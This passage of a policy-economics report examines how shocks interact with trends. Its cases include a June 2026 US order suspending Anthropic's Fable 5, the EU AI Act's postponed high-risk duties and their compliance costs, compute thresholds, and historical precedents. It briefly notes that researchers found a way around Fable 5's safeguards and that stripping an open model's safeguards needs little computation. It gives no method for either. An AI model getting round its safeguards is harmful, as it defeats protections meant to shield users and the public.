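The order may affect how companies prepare more than it affected what they bought in June. Kahn argues that even a temporary ban has made customers recognize that it might be unwise to rely on American models for anything essential, and that many more US companies are now talking about open models.

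To add a second supplier, a company has to test the new model on its own tasks, adapt its software and satisfy its lawyers. Afterwards, it can easily move work from one model to the other. A company that sets up a fallback in case of another order can also use it the next time a cheaper model appears, so an 18-day interruption could make customers more sensitive to price for years. This would be an interaction between the order and the availability of cheap, capable models, because few companies would have paid to set up a fallback without such models, and many would have put it off without the order.

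This is still mostly a prediction. Companies can talk about open models without adopting them, and they often lose interest in backup plans once a disruption ends. A researcher could test the prediction by comparing firms that lost Fable 5 with firms that had never used it, and counting how many suppliers each group paid a year later.

### Other countries' dependence on American models

Governments outside the United States had more reason to worry, because the order was aimed at foreigners. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had been using Anthropic's Mythos models to find weaknesses in their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. According to a Financial Times report cited by Kahn, advisers to Andy Burnham, then likely to become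 Britain's prime minister, were working on a plan to depend less on large US technology companies.

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. That is probably right about Washington's motive, since the order hit American users just as hard. But a government deciding whether to run its tax office or power grid on a foreign model has to consider what Washington can do, whatever its motive was this time.

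Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though an ally, built its own system, as did China, and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. If AI follows this pattern, the effects of the June 2026 suspension will appear in budgets over ten years or more.

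Most countries can't build their own equivalent of the leading AI models, as Europe did with GPS. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI, and the cost of training the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, share computing capacity with their neighbors, and keep open-weight models running on their own machines as a backup.

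That hedge is realistic only because open-weight models have become good and cheap, so here the trend and the order probably reinforce each other. The hedge also has weaknesses. A downloaded model keeps working but soon falls behind, and the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing the next one. Kahn adds that the US government might bar American firms from using Chinese models. A Chinese model is also not the only alternative. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American supplier, for its cyber defenses.

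Some national plans also predate the order. South Korea had already started a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, so its spending on them is not a response to the events of June 2026, though officials may now find it easier to ask for more money.

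## EU AI Act duties and falling inference costs

Unlike the order to Anthropic, which took effect the day it arrived, the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, gave companies two years' notice of its main duties. Six days before those duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, an amendment took effect that postponed them to December 2, 2027. Companies will do roughly the same compliance work 16 months later, and the price of running AI models is likely to fall a great deal in that time. Whether that makes the duties easier to bear depends mostly on how much of the saving a company can keep.

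### The high-risk duties

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts few duties on most ordinary software. It calls a middle group of uses high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit, and AI that keeps machines, transport or surgical robots safe.

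A company that sells such a system must meet requirements on several subjects. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of the main ones in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Requirement | Typical work | Cost per system per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Checking that the data are accurate and represent the people affected | €2,763 |
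| Records | Writing technical documents and keeping logs | €4,390 |
| Information | Explaining to customers what the system can and cannot do | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | Making sure that people can monitor the system and stop it | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Testing for errors and for attacks | €10,733 |
| Total | | €29,277 |

The seller also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Before the sale, the seller must check that the AI system complies with the law. Most sellers of stand-alone systems, such as software for job applications, can do this check themselves, while makers of medical devices and some other products often need an outside body to do it.

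### Where the €29,300 comes from

Press articles often give €29,300 as the Act's yearly cost per system. Song (2026), a Korean news report from October, took the number from SQ Magazine. The breakdown in SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics* matches the table above to the euro, so the figure is more than five years old. Renda and colleagues, a team led by the Brussels research institute CEPS, finished their study for the Commission in April 2021. They estimated the cost of the requirements set out in a 2020 policy paper, years before the EU agreed on the final law.

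The team listed the tasks each requirement would involve and took the time for each from standard tables the German government uses. This came to 343 hours a year, or about €11,000 at €32 an hour. They added €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time employee, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for data.

Some of these choices make the total too low, because it leaves out lawyers and consultants, and several industry experts told the team that €32 an hour was not enough for AI specialists. But the total also assumes that a company does none of this work already. After allowing for existing practice and learning over time, the team cut its estimate for 2025 by about 36%, to roughly €18,700.

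The €29,277 figure is also based on a system that costs €170,000 to develop, and equals 17% of that amount. The study assumes that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs, so a system that costs twice as much to develop also costs twice as much to keep compliant. That may be reasonable for large systems, but it doesn't work for small ones. By this method, a company that spends €20,000 building software for job applications on a bought model would have compliance costs of only about €3,400 a year, although its staff would have to read the same law. Within one system, however, the cost does not depend on how many times customers use it, so it is a fixed compliance cost in the sense used here.

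### The higher estimates

The higher estimates come mostly from the quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimate that setting one up and taking a first product through it costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. These numbers come from interviews with one expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees and one medical device. Six of the eleven people who answered a survey at the team's workshop found them the most realistic estimates.

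The team then assumed that half of the set-up costs stay the same however small the company is. The table shows the formula's first-year results for one product at a company with no quality system. The row for ten employees uses the same formula, but the study does not calculate results for that size.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
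| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

These costs are much higher than €29,300, and they are highest per employee for small companies. But the range includes up to about €98,000 for outside audits, which sellers of most stand-alone systems don't need under the final law. The range also doesn't apply in full to companies that already have a quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to count the cost of a quality system at all, because most companies making AI systems already had one. That is probably true of medical device makers, but less so of software start-ups.

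The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the cost to European businesses at €31 billion over five years. This matches the study's projections for 2021 to 2025 if one takes the highest forecast of AI spending, assumes every AI system is high-risk, and ignores existing practice. The study expected about 10% of systems to be high-risk. With that share and existing practice included, its projections for the same years add up to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion including the checks before sale. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called the €31 billion figure grossly exaggerated, and a Commission official told Tech Monitor that the costs were "largely overstated".

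CEPS had a weaker case against another of the think tank's figures, a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business. The study itself gives €401,450 as the top of its range for a company with 100 employees and no quality system.

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), written for the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, repeats the €31 billion figure and puts the initial costs for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000. The lower number is the top of the study's range for a company with no quality system, yet the article is about makers of machines and medical devices, which it says already follow the world's strictest rules. For a company of that size with a quality system, the study's range is €159,000 to €202,000. The €600,000 seems to be the sum of three figures from a German study, including a yearly operating cost of €300,000, which does not belong in an initial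 cost.

The Commission may have made a newer estimate in April 2026. According to an American opinion piece that Song summarizes, it put the additional cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for some systems whose makers already follow product safety and quality rules. This range is third-hand but close to the 2021 figure, so €29,300 is a reasonable number to use in calculations for a company with a quality system in place.

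### Compliance as a share of total cost

The trend in this case is the falling price of inference. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall about 31-fold (13^(16/12)) over the 16 months of the delay.

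Suppose a company spends €100,000 a year on inference for one high-risk system when the duties begin. Compliance adds €29,300 a year, or 23% of the total. A year later, the same use costs €7,700 and compliance is 79% of the total. After two years, compliance is 98%.

That calculation assumes that customers use the system no more than before, although lower prices usually increase use.

| Growth in use per year | Compliance share at the start | After one year | After two years |
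|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 79% | 98% |
| 4-fold | 23% | 49% | 76% |
| 13-fold | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 20-fold | 23% | 16% | 11% |

If use grows 13-fold, the company's inference spending stays at €100,000 and the share stays at 23%. Growth that fast seems unlikely for many high-risk uses, because the number of exams or loan applications in a country does not rise 13-fold in a year. But a company can spend the saving on a better model or have the model work longer on each application. The 13-fold fall in price is for a fixed level of ability, so a company that always buys the newest model may save very little.

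The 13-fold rate is also uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites earlier Epoch AI figures ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold, with about 40-fold for mid-range tests. With constant use, compliance's share of the total would rise quickly at any of these rates, reaching 58% after 16 months at 3.2-fold, 90% at 13-fold and 98% at 40-fold.

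A company can be better off even when compliance takes up a rising share of its bill. With constant use, the total bill falls from €129,300 to €37,000 in the first year, and nearly all of what remains is compliance. An industry group that quoted only the 98% figure would be accurate, but that figure doesn't show whether companies can afford the rule.

### The break-even number of uses

A better measure is how many times customers have to use a system before it pays for its compliance. If each use is worth *v* to the company, costs *p* in inference and costs *h* in human oversight, the company earns v − p − h per use, and it breaks even at

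number of uses = F ÷ (v − p − h),

where F is the fixed compliance cost. With F = €29,300, v = €0.50, p = €0.40 and no cost for oversight, the company earns 10 cents per use and needs 293,000 uses a year. A year later, inference costs about 3 cents, the company earns 47 cents, and 62,400 uses are enough. After that, there is little left to save. Even if inference were free, the company would need 58,600 uses.

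| Uses needed per year | At the start | After 1 year | After 16 months | After 2 years | If inference were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight cost per use | 293,000 | 62,400 | 60,200 | 58,900 | 58,600 |
| Oversight costs €0.10 per use | Cannot break even | 79,400 | 75,700 | 73,700 | 73,300 |
| AI does the records and customer information | 213,000 | 45,400 | 43,700 | 42,800 | 42,600 |
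| AI does that, and oversight costs €0.10 | Cannot break even | 57,700 | 55,100 | 53,600 | 53,300 |
| AI does everything except human oversight | 78,000 | 16,600 | 16,000 | 15,700 | 15,600 |

With oversight at 10 cents per use, the company at first earns nothing on each use, so it can't break even at any volume. Within months, cheaper inference makes each use profitable. From then on, oversight costs more than inference, and after two years about 40 times as much. The second row counts some oversight twice, since the €29,300 already includes €7,764 for it. Without that €7,764, the figure in the last column would be about 54,000.

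At the study's wage of €32 an hour, 10 cents pays for about 11 seconds of work. A full minute costs 53 cents, more than the whole use is worth. If the law requires someone to properly review every application, no fall in the price of inference will make this product profitable. If it's enough to check one application in five for a minute, oversight costs about 11 cents per application. Renda and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that oversight takes a tenth of one employee's time, however much customers use the system. How strictly regulators interpret oversight could matter more to small companies than any of the estimates of F.

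The last three rows of the table assume that AI does some of the compliance work at almost no cost. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that compliance has to move toward automation because AI systems change too fast for people to keep checking them by hand. They propose one program that inspects a system for breaches of the law and another that fixes the breaches. Their paper is a research plan and does not measure any savings. They also point out that wrongly approving a system is especially serious, since the company could face penalties and people could get hurt.

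Some of the savings look likely anyway. Records and customer information, which account for about €8,000 of the €29,300, are writing tasks. The German AI association KIBV (2026) reports that a small legal technology company found about a thousand pages of applicable rules too much to study, and a language model can read that many pages in minutes. Security testing is also getting cheaper. A company would still need a responsible person to check the results, so the last row is closer to a limit than a forecast.

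### When customers get the saving

The break-even calculation assumes each use stays worth 50 cents while the price of inference falls sharply. That is reasonable for a bank that builds its own credit software, because each automatic decision still saves it the same staff time. It is much less reasonable for a company that sells its software, because competitors' inference costs are falling too, which lets them cut prices. The next table covers a product with 100,000 uses a year.

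| Yearly profit | Without the duties | With the duties |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | €10,000 | −€19,300 |
| December 2027, if customers still pay €0.50 | €48,700 | €19,400 |
| December 2027, if customers get the whole saving | €10,000 | −€19,300 |
| December 2027, if the price stays 25% above the cost of inference | €300 | −€29,000 |

In the second row, a seller facing the duties in August 2026 would have withdrawn the product, much as the owner of a marginal coal plant closed it when gas prices were too low to justify buying filters. By December 2027, inference costs have fallen enough for the same seller to comply and make a profit. In the third row, the delay only postpones the withdrawal. The last row is the worst because the seller's margin shrinks along with the price while the fixed cost stays the same, so the product would need about 9 million uses a year to break even.

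Sellers whose software is hard to replace, perhaps because a hospital has connected it to its patient records, are probably closest to the second row. Sellers that add only a little software to a model anyone can buy are probably closest to the last. The same fall in prices can therefore make the duties affordable for one company and ruinous for another. An estimate of the average cost per system does not reflect this difference.

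### Small firms after the EU's data protection law

The closest precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It created paperwork and legal work for many small firms, and the amount was not reduced in proportion to their smaller sales.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors in the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely.

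Other studies found larger effects from the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and that new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies in many countries and found that those exposed to the law lost about 8% of their profits. The loss was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while the largest ones had no significant loss.

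These studies differ on how long the effects last partly because they measure different things. Websites went back to their old suppliers within months, perhaps because few companies had been fined. Developers did not later build the apps they had skipped in 2018, even once they were used to the law. Counting apps overstates the damage, since a popular app and an abandoned hobby project each count as one. Still, the studies suggest looking for lasting harm among products that never reach the market.

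The GDPR does not isolate the effect of fixed costs, because it also restricted what companies could do with personal data. Some of the apps may have disappeared because they depended on data they could no longer collect. The AI Act's high-risk duties also cover far fewer companies. An analyst could reasonably use the GDPR studies to predict which companies will suffer, but not how many.

### The case for and against the delay

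*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, moves the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) reports that the duties for AI built into products move from August 2027 to August 2028. The new dates are fixed, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more of a burden than expected. It does not mention the price of inference as a reason.

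The strongest argument for the delay is that the standards are not ready. They are supposed to explain what counts as, for example, sufficient accuracy. Without them, a company has to guess, pay consultants and possibly redo the work once the standards arrive. Some products also need approval from an outside body that a country may not have appointed yet. Any extra costs caused by late standards or missing approval bodies protect nobody, and the European Commission argued when it proposed the amendment that these costs could be significant.

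Companies also say that the duties put them off building useful systems. Bonefeld-Dahl, a lobbyist, describes a manufacturer whose night-time production kept stopping because animals set off its safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, then read the requirements and gave up. A camera that decides whether a machine stops for a person is the kind of system that lawmakers wanted companies to test carefully. But the factory would plausibly have been no less safe with the camera and simpler tests.

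The delay leaves people who apply for jobs, loans or university places less protected, because for another 16 months companies can sell software that judges them without meeting the high-risk duties. Since inference is getting cheaper, such software will probably handle many more decisions in those months than it did in the previous 16. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to read the amendment as a general pause, and other laws, including the GDPR and those against discrimination, still apply. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) notes that companies still have to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot.

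The effect of the delay may also outlast the 16 months. The original Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. If the exemption date moves too, as the Commission proposed, systems sold before December 2027 can stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Sellers then have a good reason to launch early. Many coal plants similarly ran until the mercury rule's deadline, but they then had to comply or close.

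The main duties come back in December 2027 largely unchanged, which supports the objection by Raposo, a critic of the Act itself, that the amendment is "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only bought time. But the objection understates some smaller changes. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as high-risk for that reason. It gives medium-sized companies some of the relief that small ones already had. The Commission can also limit duties for products whose own safety laws give equal protection, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives August 2, 2027 as its deadline.

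On balance, the missing standards justify some delay, but falling inference costs are a poor argument for it. A company that can keep the saving could have complied a few months after August 2026 anyway, although it might have had to withdraw its product until then. A company that has to pass the saving on will be no better off in December 2027. The delay would help small companies more if the Commission used the time to cut F, for instance by publishing templates for the records, or to say how much checking human oversight requires.

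### Thresholds measured in training computation

The delay does not cover the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These rules depend partly on how much computation a developer used for training. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶.

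Such a threshold made sense when a model's ability depended mostly on the size of its training run, but better training methods make it less useful every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers can match a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations about 27 months later using only 10²⁵, which is right at the threshold.

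Developers can also move computation from training to use. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ training calculations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that does more computation during use. The second model is well below the EU's threshold. Ansari finds that none of the threshold rules in the EU, the United States and Britain places any duty on computation at the time of use.

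Falling inference prices speed this up. At a 13-fold annual decline, running a model 100 times on one question costs about as much as running it once did 22 months earlier. A technique that only a wealthy laboratory could afford when lawmakers set the threshold becomes routine before they revise it.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Gomes points out that many such models may fall below the thresholds for the heaviest duties, and that removing a model's safeguards takes too little computation to trigger any duties.

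The threshold still has advantages. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will take, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The EU's threshold also creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can change the number or designate a smaller model on other evidence. Ansari accepts thresholds as a useful first screen, but not as the whole system.

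Rules for computation at the time of use would be harder to enforce than rules for training. A company that rents out chips for training deals with a few large, identifiable customers, whereas one that sells inference handles huge numbers of small requests, and checking them raises privacy problems. Ansari assesses twenty possible measures, such as monitoring requests or verifying which model a company is really running, and finds that companies already sell the basic technology for fifteen of them. None would work against a determined government that runs its own models. Measures that rely on a cloud company are also much less effective when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

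The high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, so they do not have this weakness. Software that rejects job applicants is high-risk whether it runs on the largest model available or on a small one in the employer's own office. Such software is hard to find, however, because cheap inference lets many more companies, including very small ones, build it for themselves.

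## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The EU's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so their row in the table below contains only forecasts. The other seven shocks have already happened.

| Shock | Trend | Substitute | Who gained | How long the effect lasted | Evidence on the shock's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the bracero program, 1964 | Farm machines | Harvesters for tomatoes, nothing for lettuce | Probably harvester makers, but not US farm workers | Briefly for tomatoes, many years for lettuce | Good for wages, weak for jobs |
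| Response to Three Mile Island, 1979 | Rising costs, slower growth in demand | Spare capacity at other plants | Unclear | Decades, if the accident was the cause | Poor |
| Mercury limits, in force 2015 | Cheap shale gas | Gas plants | Gas producers | Perhaps a few years, since many plants would have closed anyway | Fairly good: 5–6 gigawatts |
| Bank rules after 2008 | Online lending | Mortgage companies | Mortgage companies, increasingly online ones | Still visible in 2025 | Fairly good: half to three-quarters |
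| Chip card rule, 2015 | Online shopping | For thieves, online payments and fuel pumps | Banks, at the expense of shops | Counterfeit debit fraud was back at its old rate by 2021 | Rough: under half of the rise in online fraud |
| Chip export controls, 2022 | Cheaper training, Chinese subsidies | Weaker, rented or Chinese chips | Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers | Continuing | Poor |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Cheap open-weight models | Claude Opus 4.8, Chinese models | Nobody clearly | 18 days, perhaps longer for backup plans | Poor, but probably small |
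| EU high-risk duties, due December 2027 | Falling inference costs | Software that is not high-risk | Probably larger firms | Not yet begun | Forecasts only |

The evidence is best where a shock hit some places harder than others. Some states had many braceros and others had none, and some counties' banks were more exposed to the new rules than others, so researchers could compare them. The mercury rule applied everywhere, but it had a deadline in a particular year and there were records for each plant. The June order switched off Fable 5 for every customer on the same day, so there is no unaffected group of users to compare with.

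### Dates and directions

One way to sum up the cases is that the shock sets the date of a change and the trend sets its direction. Tomatoes and coal fit this fairly well. California's tomato growers would probably have bought harvesters eventually, but they rushed to buy them when the braceros left. Cheap gas had already made many coal plants unprofitable when closures jumped in the year of the mercury deadline. Mortgages fit only partly. Shadow banks gained share when the rules arrived, but the rules also set the direction by pushing business away from banks. Online lending, the trend, mostly influenced which shadow banks got that business.

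In other cases the shock did not even determine when the change happened. Utilities began cancelling reactors in large numbers in 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident. The combined share of five Chinese companies on OpenRouter was about the same before and after the June order.

Sometimes the shock changed the direction of a trend. If San's patent study is right, the end of the bracero program influenced which farm machines inventors worked on for at least 15 years afterward. Chinese subsidies had failed for years to persuade many chipmakers to buy domestic equipment, and the export controls gave them a reason to. The saying works for the spread of things that already exist, but it is a poor guide to what people will invent or build after a shock.

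### Too much credit for the shock

Observers overstated the effect of the shock in at least five cases. Two-fifths of US nuclear cancellations came before Three Mile Island, yet Hultman and Koomey (2013) call it "tempting" to explain changes in support for nuclear power by famous accidents. Politicians blamed coal's decline on environmental rules that caused a small part of it, and many people blamed chip cards for a rise in online fraud that mostly had other causes. Labor Secretary Wirtz credited the end of the bracero program with raising wages, but wages also rose in states without braceros.

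The June order drew similar coverage within days. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described an opening for Chinese rivals. Li (2026), in the Chinese trade article *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, asked in the title whether the ban had set off an explosion in open-source AI, and reported that shares linked to Chinese open-source developers had jumped the following Monday. Li also quoted Yash Patel, head of the AI company Applied Compute, who had heard more in the past month than in the previous year from companies that did not want to depend on one supplier. The article appeared on June 17, so all but five days of that month came before the order. Patel also said that customers were now paying by usage and wanted cheaper models, a reason unrelated to US policy.

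Mortgages are an exception, because the bank rules probably account for most of the shift. The economists who wrote about braceros in 1965 and 1966 may have underestimated the shock's effect. They were right about wages, but they assumed farm machines would spread anyway.

A shock is an easy explanation because it has a date and someone to blame or thank. But five out of eight probably overstates how often people wrongly choose that explanation, because researchers have more reason to study a popular belief when they suspect it is wrong.

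### Ready substitutes

A shock can have a large effect whether or not people have something else to turn to. In some cases they did, and turned to mortgage companies, gas plants or tomato harvesters. Lettuce growers had no such machine, and their output fell a lot and stayed low. Chinese AI developers have no equal replacement for Nvidia's best chips, and China is still short of computing power. The effect can also be small where a substitute exists. Fable 5's customers could go straight back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the order hardly changed what they bought.

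The claim holds for sellers but is mostly wrong about buyers. When customers can switch to a good substitute, the seller that the rule restricts is hurt, but the customers lose little. Electricity users barely noticed when a gas plant replaced a coal plant. Without a substitute, buyers bear more of the loss. Anthropic avoided most of the damage because the easiest substitute for its new model was its own older one.

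### Business that moves to exempt firms

Rules that cover only some firms often move business to the others. The bank rules moved about 12 percentage points of mortgage market share to shadow banks. Nvidia has lost much of the Chinese market to domestic chipmakers since the export controls began. The chip card rule similarly moved some fraud online and probably some to fuel pumps.

The June order is the main exception. It covered a single company, yet the share of Ramp's business customers paying for Anthropic rose the next month. The most likely reasons are that the order lasted 18 days and left Anthropic's other models on sale. The bank rules, by contrast, had years to take effect and covered most of what a bank does in the mortgage market.

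A rule that covers everyone can also shift business from some companies to others. The EU's data protection law shifted it from small technology suppliers to large ones, at least for a few months, and the AI Act's high-risk duties could have a similar effect.

### Whether the trends caused the shocks

The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have already worked out, and politics, which determines whether officials want to act. Policy changes when the streams meet during a short "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that the solution usually has to exist already, because attention often moves on before anyone can design one, and that most windows close before anyone uses them.

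Both the 1979 accident and the June order fit this description. The accident made reactor safety an urgent problem and weakened President Carter's support for nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had quality rules that it could tighten. In June 2026 the problem was that the Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The solution was a type of letter that the Commerce Department had long sent to chip companies, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may have made officials more willing to send one. The order applied this existing tool to a new target, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known US use of export controls of its kind.

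One weakness of Kingdon's framework is that someone looking back can find three streams behind almost any new policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also lists a "stability problem" among the framework's limitations. The framework explains why a policy changes better than why it stays the same, as the bracero program did for 22 years.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that reveal a danger and push people to demand action. In *After Disaster*, he found that their results depend on the kind of disaster. The highly visible Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law, while Three Mile Island, whose effects were hard to see, had less concrete results because the debate over nuclear power was already polarized.

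That seems to conflict with *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an online essay, which says that the public successfully demanded more regulation after the accident. Both can be right, because the regulator could tighten its rules without waiting for Congress. The essay uses the accident to predict how Americans would respond if AI visibly caused serious damage. The June order came even though nobody is known to have suffered harm from the bypass, and most people learned about the bypass only because of the order. An analyst who expected AI rules to follow a public accident would not have predicted the order.

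Paul Pierson, a political scientist who studies slow change, sorts events by whether the cause and the outcome are each quick or slow. *Tempo of change* (2008), a blog post on the idea, gives a tornado as an example in which both are quick and global warming as one in which both are slow. An earthquake has a slow cause and a quick outcome, while a meteorite strike has a quick cause and a slow outcome.

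Much of the nuclear industry's decline had slow causes and took years. For the reactors that were half-built in 1979, the accident was more of a sudden cause with lasting effects. Models' hacking ability had been growing for well over a year before officials issued the June order in one day. The order could affect other governments' budgets for many years, and weekly traffic figures cannot detect an outcome that slow.

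The June order is the only one of the eight cases in which a trend clearly helped cause the shock. Rising hacking ability helped bring about the order, while a different trend, cheap open-weight models, gave customers an alternative. Better AI probably also made chips seem more worth controlling in 2022. The other shocks mostly had causes separate from the trends. Lawsuits set the timetable for the mercury rule, and a financial crisis led to the bank rules. In most of the cases, it is therefore reasonable to ask what the shock would have done without the trend.

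### The shocks that people forget

A more basic problem with all the cases is that people remember and study shocks that came before a big change in an industry and forget the ones that didn't.

In an invented example, 100 industries are each hit by a shock. A strong trend is already under way in 55 of them, and 15 of those change dramatically. Five of the other 45 change dramatically.

| | Dramatic change | Little change |
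|---|---|---|
| Shock with a strong trend | 15 | 40 |
| Shock without a trend | 5 | 40 |

A shock and a strong trend together transform an industry in only 15 of 55 cases, or 27%. The trend still matters, since the figure without one is 11%. A strong trend is present in 75% of the 20 dramatic changes, so studying only those changes could lead someone to conclude that a shock and a trend together usually transform an industry.

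The real numbers for this table cannot come from the eight cases, because most were chosen for having transformed something. The June order and the EU duties are partial exceptions, because they were included for being recent and neither has transformed anything so far.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

A better example of a shock that had little lasting effect began on March 31, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI cut off users in Italy, made changes, and restored access on April 28. AI use was growing quickly at the time, so the case involved both a shock and a trend.

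*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare programmers' activity on GitHub, the code-sharing site, in Italy with activity in France and Portugal. It covered 88,022 users and counted new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. During the four weeks of the ban, Italian programmers produced 6.4% less than they otherwise would have. In the next four weeks, their output was 0.7% below its earlier level, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. They recovered but did not make up the lost work in that time. The loss comes to about half a percent of a year's output.

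The true loss may be smaller because Italian output had already drifted down relative to the other two countries during the eight weeks before the ban. That drift is not statistically significant, but using only the last four of those weeks as the baseline reduces the estimated loss to about 4%.

Other research on the same ban shows how easily an early result can exaggerate a shock. Less than three weeks after the ban began, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers had fallen by about half for two business days. This figure covered only software releases, which a typical user in the sample made on about one day in forty, and total activity had not changed.

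Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 users. They found no significant overall effect in the first four working days without ChatGPT. Programmers resolved fewer reported problems, but those with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to be active for the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. In Bonabi and colleagues' data, by contrast, beginners gained the most from having ChatGPT. Four days is a short time for measuring programming work, so the longer study by Bonabi and colleagues deserves more weight on the overall loss.

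Programmers had ways to limit the damage. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, kept working, and searches for VPN services, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy. Rival chatbots probably didn't help much. Bonabi and colleagues note that Google's Bard didn't reach Europe until July 2023, and Anthropic's Claude arrived even later.

The ban did affect financial markets while it lasted. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. Losing a chatbot for four weeks could hardly reduce a company's value by that much, so either investors feared a longer or wider ban, or something else hurt those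 firms at the same time.

Italy's ban is not a randomly chosen example of the forgotten shocks either. Economists studied it because it was sudden and GitHub's records were public. Many shocks with even smaller effects have probably never been studied.

### Which historical cases resemble AI

The biggest difference between the AI cases and the historical ones is speed. The price that US power plants paid for gas fell by about two-thirds between 2008 and 2016, enough to upend the coal industry. At Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year, the cost of a given level of AI ability falls by the same proportion in just over five months. EPA's 2011 forecast went badly wrong because gas prices moved over several years. A similar forecast for an AI rule could be out of date before the rule takes effect.

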